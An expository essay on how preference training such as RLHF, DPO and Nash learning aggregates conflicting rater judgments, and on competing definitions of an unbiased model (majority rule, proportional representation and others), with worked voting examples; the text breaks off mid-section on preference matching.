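# What it could mean for a preference-trained language model to be unbiased

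## How preference training turns many people's judgments into one model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, which gives it broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering. At this stage, it will reproduce the insults and errors in its sources as readily as anything else. Developers then train it further on human judgments about its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training makes the kind they preferred more likely.

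The people who compare a model's answers often disagree. If they disagree about whether a sum is correct, somebody has probably made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether an answer about immigration is good, they may simply hold different values, and the model still has to give some answer. Calling the resulting model biased or unbiased relies on a view about how developers should combine these conflicting judgments. There are several such views, and some are incompatible. Where they differ depends on details of the training procedure, so this section describes the procedure first.

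### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Later work took this version of preference training as its template. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts (the requests that users type in). The team then trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. The resulting model, before preference training, is the reference model.

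The contractors then acted as raters. The reference model produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a rater ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, each with a better and a worse answer. Other teams ask for a graded judgment ("much better", "slightly better"), but Lambert reports in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards how strongly the rater preferred one answer to the other.

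Raters often disagree, even on ordinary requests. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed about 73% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, the researchers themselves picked the same best answer out of four only about 60% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions against treating such labels as ground truth, because two reasonable raters may differ and a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

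From the comparisons the developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ is the first answer's lead over the second. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is chosen, and a lead of two points means 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the sum of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all the comparisons. If 55 of 100 raters choose the first of two answers and nothing else constrains the scores,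 the best fit puts that answer ahead by $\log(55/45)$, or 0.20. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. For that reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, advises against reading a raw score as a measure of absolute value.

Preference training combines raters' judgments by fitting one network to all of their comparisons, without ever holding a vote. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most of the comparisons to save money, so they seldom knew how a second person would have judged the same pair. If one rater prefers a cautious answer about gun laws and another prefers a blunt answer to a similar prompt about drug laws, the same network scores both, so its scores fall somewhere in between.

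*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats preference training as a relative of voting, explains that the usual reading of this step assumes that raters are interchangeable, that each answer has one true quality, and that disagreement is noise around it. Where raters want different things, fitting the scores involves applying an aggregation rule as well as estimation. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one policy, and few developers chose theirs on purpose.

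### From a score to a policy

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives its possible answers. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for that of the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

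The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Developers use the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was fitted on, and because without the penalty the model may learn to give only one high-scoring answer.

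The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. For a single prompt, the objective rearranges into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and the KL part is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$.

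So the ideal trained policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. This form of preference training can only reweight answers the reference model could already give, since an answer with probability zero stays at zero. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta=0.1$, which makes a minority's preferred answer very unlikely to appear. (Halpern and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse quantity, so a large $\beta$ in their survey means a weak penalty.) Training is meant to reach this optimum, but in practice only approximates it.

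Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. They solve the last formula for the reward and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO still aggregates people's judgments. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss function in both RLHF and DPO as a ballot box that nobody sees.

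Developers have changed many parts of this process since 2022. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, still has an RLHF stage with Bradley–Terry scores, alongside other stages for reasoning and code. For the RLHF stage, it collected no new human comparisons, but took prompts from a public data set and used an existing open reward model to score the answers. In other pipelines, a language model compares the answers. The formulas are the same, but human raters influence the new model less directly, through whatever judgments shaped the scoring model.

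### What "biased" means, and where bias can enter

To call something biased is to claim that it departs systematically from some standard, and the claim is incomplete until the speaker names the standard. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that has learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh. It may show no bias relative to Pittsburgh traffic, but it is badly biased relative to driving in the United States as a whole. Standards can also conflict. A developer who thinks present statistics reflect an injustice may deliberately train on data that depart from them, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

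The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a related account in his book *Bias*, but other philosophers dispute it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, denies that the word "bias" has a neutral sense as well as a critical one. A reviewer of *Bias* raises a case more relevant to language models, in which a basketball referee misreads a rule and penalises the wrong player every time, whichever team that player is on. He systematically departs from the rules, but it would be odd to call him biased, because he favours nobody. If that is right, a norm alone is not enough to support a charge of bias. One must also say which parties the norm treats alike, and the definitions of an unbiased model differ on this.

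A departure can enter a preference-trained model in three places: the choice of whom to ask, the method of combining their answers, and the choice of which outputs to measure.

The question of who is asked covers the choice of raters and of the prompts and instructions they are given. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, selected partly for agreeing with the researchers on a screening task. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Such skews can reinforce themselves. *Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a loop in which a developer gathers most data from the most active users, the system then serves those users best, and they use it more and supply still more data.

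Whether such a skew is a fault depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the people the model affects. A developer has good reason to screen raters for agreement with the designers if they serve in the first role, but not if they serve in the third.

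Raters also may not have preferences to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no stable view about. Removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This means that some apparent disagreement between raters is instability within individual raters, though it doesn't show that the remaining raters were right.

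Even a perfect sample of sincere raters leaves open how to combine their answers. If a team takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, it treats a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split as the same result, while keeping the percentages preserves the difference. How to treat disagreement depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have. If they are stand-ins for the designers, or witnesses to a plain fact, disagreement is mostly error and it makes sense to average it out. If they are reporting a community's standards or exercising authority over the model, the disagreement is part of what the developer set out to capture. The definitions of "unbiased" that follow are mainly rival accounts of how to combine answers, and they matter most in the last two cases.

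Whether an evaluator notices a bias depends on the choice of test prompts, format and judges. A model may decline to take sides in a multiple-choice survey and still write a better essay for one side than for the other. The test is especially weak when the judges come from the same pool as the raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called this perilous in 2019, because success with those judges shows only that the training fitted them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about reward models trained on the judgments of raters under prolonged strain. If the held-out comparisons come from equally strained raters, the test cannot detect the effect of the strain. Ouyang and colleagues found that newly hired raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. This is somewhat reassuring, but the new raters came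 from the same two suppliers.

### A hundred raters and three answers

A small example illustrates the combining step, and later sections use it again. One hundred raters judge three answers to a contested political question. Answer A argues for one side, answer B argues for the other, and answer C sets out both. The raters fall into three groups.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
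|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | C | B |
| 25 | B | C | A |
| 20 | C | B | A |

Pooling everyone's pairwise comparisons gives these results:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first-named answer |
|---|---|
| A over B | 55% |
| A over C | 55% |
| C over B | 75% |

Some definitions also depend on how much the raters care. Assume that a rater's satisfaction is 1 when the model gives that rater's first choice, 0.6 for the second and 0 for the third. No number of "chosen" and "rejected" labels could reveal these values, because the group of 55 would make the same comparisons if their satisfaction with C were 0.1 or 0.9.

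The example keeps only one of the three places where bias can enter, the step that combines the raters' judgments. The hundred raters are the whole population, so nobody is missing from the sample, and the three answers are the only outputs to measure. Each rater also has a firm ranking and judges every pair, which is tidier than any real data set.

Even here, a single score per answer cannot reproduce the raters' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply along a chain. The raters favour A over C by 55 to 45 and C over B by 75 to 25, so the model implies odds for A over B of $(55/45)\times 3$, or about 3.7 to 1. That is a 79% preference for A, whereas the true figure is 55%. More raters or a larger network would not remove the discrepancy. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) analyse the general problem in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Even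 if each rater fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the pooled percentages may not fit any set of scores. A more detailed representation of the answers can make the problem worse, because it exposes more of the inconsistent comparisons. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise, which under idealised conditions matches the result of a voting rule called the Borda count.

Other compromises are possible, so a developer who wants an unbiased model needs a reason to choose one over the others. Five definitions of "unbiased" provide such reasons, and they differ in what counts as equal under each.

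- Following the majority treats persons as equal: each rater's choice between two answers counts once, and the answer with more support wins.
- To reflect the population in proportion is to treat population shares as equal, so that a tenth of the people has the same claim on the model's answers whichever tenth it is.
- Protecting minorities means giving groups equal weight whatever their size and judging the model by how the worst-off group fares.
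- Even treatment of opposing sides makes the sides of a question equal, however many people stand behind each, and requires help of the same quality for mirror-image requests.
- Fitting the model to each user treats users as equal by giving every one of them answers that follow their own preferences, with no common answer for all.

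## Unbiased as following the majority

Under this definition, a model is unbiased if it gives the answer that more people prefer whenever people disagree about two answers. A developer whose model gave the less popular answer would have to explain why the smaller group should prevail.

### The case for majority rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed how few assumptions lead to majority rule. His theorem concerns a choice between two options. Each voter supports one of them or abstains, and a rule turns the votes into a win for one option or a tie. May set four conditions:

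- The rule is decisive: it gives exactly one verdict for every possible pattern of votes.
- It treats voters alike, so two voters can swap ballots without changing the verdict.
- It treats options alike, so if every voter changes sides, the verdict changes sides too.
- It responds to added support. If an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. Suppose 45 people vote for A, 45 vote for B and 10 abstain. Only the totals matter, because the rule must treat voters alike. It must also treat the options alike, so equal totals must give a tie. If the ten abstainers then join A one at a time, the first breaks the tie in A's favour and the other nine cannot undo it, so A wins by 55 to 45. The same steps work for any other totals.

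Anyone who rejects majority rule between two options therefore has to give up one of the conditions. A rule that keeps the current answer unless 60% of people object favours one option, and a rule that gives experts extra votes favours some voters.

There are other arguments for following the majority. It overrules the fewest people, which in a 55–45 split means 45 rather than 55. If the raters are reporting a fact, the majority is also likely to be right. When 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This result, an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, doesn't apply where people simply want different things. Majority votes are also hard to manipulate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that settle each two-way choice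 by a separate vote, including majority rule. It shows that no participant can gain by misreporting under these rules, provided that people's preferences are weighted sums of a fixed set of features. Exaggerating a preference achieves nothing because only its direction counts.

May's theorem assumes that the rule must pick one option or declare a tie, but a language model can give different answers on different occasions. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, consider five people who split three to two, and suggest giving the majority's answer 60% of the time and the minority's 40%. Like majority rule, this lottery treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds to added support.

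So do many other lotteries, including the ones standard training produces. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and a share $s$ of raters prefers the first. The formulas for the fitted scores and the trained policy then combine to give the first answer odds of

$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a 55–45 split, the model gives the majority's answer 55% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. Majority rule is the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. May's conditions give no basis for choosing between these policies.

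One argument for majority rule is that it pleases more people. In the three-to-two case, a person picked at random gets the answer they prefer 60% of the time under majority rule and 52% under the lottery ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4$). This is a good argument if the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible on each question, but that aim goes beyond treating people as equals.

### More than two answers

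A natural way to extend majority rule to three or more answers is to compare them two at a time. A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, and a rule is Condorcet consistent if it puts that answer first whenever one exists. In the example of the hundred raters, A is the Condorcet winner because 55 prefer it to B and 55 prefer it to C.

Preference training uses the scores of all the answers, so the order below first place matters too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies a stricter test, pairwise majority consistency. If some ranking orders every pair of answers as a majority does, the rule must return that ranking. In the example it is A, then C, then B, with majorities of 55, 55 and 75. No such ranking exists when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles are closely connected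 with Arrow's impossibility theorem.

### Why standard training follows a different rule

Standard training fails both tests, even with perfect data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. (The equivalence was partly known from earlier work on ranking.)

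The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry function. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one score no longer improves the fit. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

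The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ actually has, counting a 55% preference as 0.55 of a win. The fit must match each answer's total, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. The scores therefore rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

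In the example, A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% of those with C, an average of 0.55. C wins 45% against A and 75% against B, an average of 0.60. B averages 0.35. So C comes first, although a majority prefers A to each rival. The fitted scores put C ahead of A by 0.14 and A ahead of B by 0.55, which implies these percentages:

| Comparison | Raters' real preference | Preference implied by the fitted scores |
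|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 63% |
| C over A | 45% | 53% |
| C over B | 75% | 67% |

The middle row shows the reversal. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, training with $\beta=0.1$ produces a policy that gives C about 80% of the time and A about 20%.

C leads only because raters also saw B. Without B, A would have beaten C by 55 to 45. Even with B present, the result depends on how often each pair comes up. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that all pairs are equally common, data are unlimited and any answer can have any score. If raters compared A with C more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs, A would come first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model depends on which answers the developers chose to compare. That choice is usually a by-product of how the reference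 model writes, and nobody makes it with voting in mind.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced the effect in a small language model. They invented a population in which two in five people rank colours red, green, blue and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but red has the higher Borda count. They generated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, to name a favourite colour. Standard training made it answer "red" almost every time. When they removed green from the options, the same procedure made it answer "blue". The experiment is artificial, with one prompt and three one-word answers, but it shows that the theorem's result can hold in a neural network trained with an ordinary algorithm.

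Siththaranjan and colleagues add that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda's rule. Suppose that, of the 55 raters who favour A, 20 claim to like C least. C's average drops to 0.50, B's rises to 0.45, and A wins with 0.55. The tactic is risky because if more than 40 of the 55 tried it, B would win, and all 55 like B least. Under majority rule, no rater in this example can gain by misreporting. That is not guaranteed in general with three or more answers, because a false ranking can create a cycle.

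C is appealing because it sets out both sides and nobody ranks it last. With the satisfaction values assumed earlier (1, 0.6 and 0), it also gives the highest average satisfaction, at 0.68 against 0.55 for A. But that is not why the fit puts C first, because comparisons do not show how satisfied anyone is. C would still come first if a second choice were worth only 0.1, which would lower its average satisfaction to 0.28. Someone who prefers C because it satisfies people more has a case against majority rule, but Borda counts do not support that case.

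### One rater per comparison

Xiao and colleagues found that standard training does respect majorities when exactly one rater labels each pair. Each recorded preference is then 100% or 0%, and an answer's total is the number of rivals it beats. A Condorcet winner in such data beats all of them, so it gets the highest score. Ranking answers by this total is a voting method called the Copeland rule. Developers often pay for one label per comparison, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, and Xiao and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for why standard training works well in practice.

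The result is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is the one person who labeled it. Suppose a different rater, picked at random from the hundred, judges each pair in the example. A wins both of its comparisons 30% of the time, C wins both of its comparisons 34% of the time, and B does so 11% of the time. In the remaining 25%, each answer wins once. The fit follows the labels, but the labels make C the overall winner more often than A. In a large data set, one network also scores many similar prompts. This blends labels from different raters again and probably restores something like the original percentages.

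Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities largely incidental, a product of tight budgets. For developers who can afford several raters per pair, they propose taking a majority vote on each pair first and then fitting the scores to the results. In the example, A then has two wins, C has one and B has none, so the ranking is A, C, B, as pairwise majority consistency requires.

### When a reward model cannot give every answer its own score

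The results so far assume that training can set each answer's score freely. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so it can't raise one answer's score without also changing the scores of similar answers. Ge and colleagues model this by treating each answer as a list of numbers and a reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, where each rater has their own weights. They study a broad family of rules that fit the weights by minimising a convex loss, including Bradley–Terry, and prove that any rule in it can violate pairwise majority consistency. Such a rule can even rank one answer above another when every rater prefers the second.

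Their counterexample uses three answers that a majority ranks in one order and a minority in the reverse order, plus a near-copy of each. Everyone agrees that one near-copy is slightly better than its original, but the two are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. The disputed comparisons between very different answers determine the weights, which rank the near-copy below its original. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the effect to a limited budget. Disagreement between raters keeps the weights from growing without bound, and the comparisons that are most frequent, or whose answers are furthest apart, have the most influence on how the budget is allocated.

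Ge and colleagues found that penalising the reward model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair restores pairwise majority consistency, at least where some weighted sum can produce the majority's ranking. But every linear rule based only on which side has the majority can still override a unanimous preference. They then constructed a rule that meets both requirements, though they did not train a model with it. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some set of weights can put there and chooses the one with the most majority wins, never placing an answer above one that everybody prefers to it.

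Two papers from 2026 show how far the problem extends. Hollender and Kraiczy find that a more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve it. Both failures remain possible when a polynomial of any fixed degree replaces the weighted sum, and small neural networks with one hidden layer can still override unanimous preferences. If the training comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length, a linear reward respects unanimity but can still go against the majority. The majority test matters more with thousands of human raters, because they hardly ever all agree.

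*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) replaces the loss with a linear programme, a standard optimisation method. The method adds a separate correction to each answer's score, choosing the smallest corrections that make the scores match every majority and every unanimous preference. Where majorities form a cycle, it drops enough pairs to break the cycle. The resulting scores meet all the majority conditions described above.

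But corrections exist only for answers in the data. A new answer is scored by the weighted sum alone, so Nasipuri and colleagues adjusted the programme to make the weighted sum as accurate as possible. They tested it on records from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. On 500 questions, the weighted sum contradicted 1.39% of the majority and unanimous preferences, compared with 17.51% for a weighted sum fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss. Both used the same 768 features, so on these records most of the Bradley–Terry errors came from the loss rather than the limits of the features. These percentages cover the preferences used for fitting, so they are little evidence of how the method would do on new questions.

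### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Another approach drops single scores. Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the share of people who would prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle, which no set of scores can. They then look for a policy that holds its own against every other policy:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

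where $\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers an answer drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from $\pi'$. This describes a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. They call the method Nash learning from human feedback. During training, the current policy writes one answer, a rival policy writes another, and the preference model's verdict serves as the reward.

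Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a voting rule known since the 1960s as maximal lotteries, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. This rule always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the example, a policy that always gives A gets at least 50% support against any rival, and no other policy does. C's big win over B, which decided the Borda count, is irrelevant because a strong rival policy would never give B. When majorities form a symmetrical cycle, the rule gives each answer a third of the time. In the colour experiment, a method of this family produced "blue" whether or not green was on the list. When majority preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time, whereas standard training settled on one colour arbitrarily.

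*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that, in practice, developers add the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, so the method finds the equilibrium of a modified game. The size of the penalty matters a lot when majorities are narrow. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, a penalty of $\beta=0.01$ produces a policy that gives A about 99% of the time, but $\beta=0.1$ produces one that gives A 49%, C 39% and B 11%. A developer who wanted to follow the majority would have to choose a weak penalty, and would lose some of the protection that the penalty provides against degenerate answers.

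### A near-tie can flip the whole policy

If support for A over B moves from 49.9% to 50.1%, a model that follows majority rule switches from always giving B to always giving A, although almost nobody has changed their mind. Hollender and Kraiczy raise this objection to pairwise majority consistency itself, and suggest that a gradual shift between the two answers would be better in many applications.

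Nash learning removes the jump only in special cases. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in their proportions makes standard training switch entirely from one answer to another, while the Nash policy still gives each of the three answers about a third of the time. But when there is a Condorcet winner, the unpenalised Nash policy always gives that answer, however narrow the margin. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that both standard training and Nash learning can collapse onto a single answer in this way.

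One reply is that the jump does little harm where it happens. If 50.1% of people hold a view, siding with the minority overrules only 0.2% more of the population than siding with the majority. This is a fair point, but developers work with samples. Even with a 51–49 split, it would take about 10,000 randomly chosen raters to put the expected result two standard errors from a tie. With a few dozen contractors, which side wins a close question depends largely on who was hired.

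Developers could also soften the rule so that narrow majorities produce mixed policies. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) analyses a family of softened rules with adjustable sharpness, and shows that every rule in it violates pairwise majority consistency except in the limit where a Condorcet winner gets all the probability. A defender of majority rule might accept that and ask only that the more popular of two answers appear more often, but this gives up what distinguished the position from lotteries. The near-tie objection is stronger here than in politics, because a legislature has to pass one law for everybody, while a language model answers the same question millions of times and doesn't have to give the same answer each time.

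### The same people may lose every time

May's theorem covers one question at a time. If 100 people vote on 100 questions and every vote splits 55–45, the average person gets their preferred answer on 55 questions. Almost everybody is near that average if opinions on different questions are unrelated. But if the same 55 people form the majority every time, they get their preferred answer on all 100 questions and the other 45 people get theirs on none. Majority rule satisfies May's conditions on every question in both cases.

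Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it means some poorer students never learn about a grant that could help them pay for college.

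A supporter of majority rule could reasonably reply that, in that case, raters judge answers to a given prompt. If a student says that money is short, most raters, rich or poor, may well prefer an answer that mentions the grant, so following the majority would protect the minority. This reply works only if users reveal their circumstances and raters judge on the user's behalf instead of their own.

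Another response is to keep majority voting but limit what it can do, as constitutions do. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply a similar limit to a different objective. They show how to maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. The same kind of cap could be added to majority rule, but whoever sets it needs some other idea of fairness to decide how much harm is too much.

The more consistently the same people side with each other across questions, the more serious the objection is. In politics, supporters of majority rule have often relied on coalitions shifting, so that people who lose one vote can win later ones. To check whether this holds for a language model, a developer would need to know which rater gave which label over many questions. Standard training pools the comparisons anonymously, so the developer can't distinguish 45 people who always lose from 100 people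 who take turns losing.

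## Unbiased as reflecting the population in proportion

Under this definition, a model is unbiased if each view appears in its answers about as often as it does among people. A group that makes up 45% of the population gets 45% of the answers to every question, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. Near-ties also matter less, because a small shift in support changes an answer's frequency by the same small amount.

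The case for proportional answers is strongest when one model serves many people. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55%, education and job training 20%, a universal basic income 15%, and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. If a million people with these views ask a model that always gives the top answer, all of them will read that a higher minimum wage is best, including the 450,000 who disagree. Newspapers take sides too, but their readers don't all get the same answer. If some of the model's readers then adopt its answer, more than 55% of the next group of raters will favour it. Slocum and colleagues worry that models may reinforce dominant views in this way, though they don't measure the effect.

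People also use models to find out what other people think. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90–10 or 20–80, and a model that only names the more popular dish doesn't show the split. The argument is convincing for market research and for simulating surveys, but it applies less to what a model should tell someone who wants advice.

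### Across answers or within one answer

"In proportion" can mean two things. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the first distributional pluralism: the model is as likely to give an answer as a member of some chosen population is. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

$$P_M(y\mid x,g)\approx P_H(y\mid x,g)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer and $g$ the population the developer has chosen. $P_M$ gives the model's probabilities and $P_H$ the people's. If 98% of people agree, the model should give nearly everyone the same answer. Developers have to estimate the right-hand side from a sample, so the target is itself uncertain.

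On the second reading, a single answer would give each view space in proportion to its support. Sorensen and colleagues define a related property, Overton pluralism, which requires an answer to include every reasonable view. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) Overton pluralism does not require proportion, so an answer could satisfy it while giving equal space to a view held by 90% of people and one held by 5%. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a poorly defined window would produce false balance, and they suggest that the answer could state how much support each view has.

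In the example of the hundred raters, the two readings lead to different policies. A model that always gives C presents both sides every time, but 80 of the 100 raters would have preferred another answer. A model that gives A 55% of the time, B 25% and C 20% is proportional across answers, but 80% of its answers argue for only one side. Most of the technical work concerns proportion across answers. A reward model scores whole answers, so the training formulas don't directly control how much space a view gets within an answer.

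A person's opinion can also differ from the answer they want from a model. Someone who favours strict gun laws may still want the model to set out both sides. Opinion surveys record people's opinions, while raters' comparisons record which answers they prefer. A developer using surveys and a developer using comparisons could therefore both aim to reflect the population in proportion and end up with different models.

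### How training departs from proportion

With two answers and a reference model that gives them equally often, standard training raises the raters' odds to the power $1/\beta$, as the previous section showed. These are the results for three values of $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model:

| Raters preferring the first answer | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
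|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Training is proportional at $\beta=1$. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. This is a form of amplification, in which a trained model favours a group by more than that group's share of the training data. Real training only approximates the optimum, so models may be less extreme than the table shows.

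Setting $\beta=1$ would not be enough, because few reference models give two answers equal probability. Xiao and colleagues point out that at $\beta=1$ the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the first answer. If the reference model gave that answer 90% of the time, the trained model gives it 93% of the time. If the reference model gave it 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 14% of the time, which under-represents the majority.

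They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, where a minority's preferences almost vanish from the output. To test how strongly reference models favor one answer over another, they generated pairs of answers with two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities within each pair. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect length is partly responsible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so a long answer is usually much less probable than a short one.

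That measurement probably overstates the problem for views, because a view can be worded in many ways and the probability of one wording is a poor guide to their total. The direction of the argument still holds, since the reference model learned from documents and its leanings need not match anyone's preferences. Xiao and colleagues also show that other penalties in the same family (f-divergences) have the same fault. Stopping the training early, as some developers do, reduces the distortion but doesn't change the target of the training.

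### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues then ask which penalty would make the trained policy reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, so that each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score. They call this preference matching. Let $R(\pi_i)$ be a bonus that depends only on the probability $\pi_i$ of answer $i$. Training then maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i\big(r_i+R(\pi_i)\big)$$

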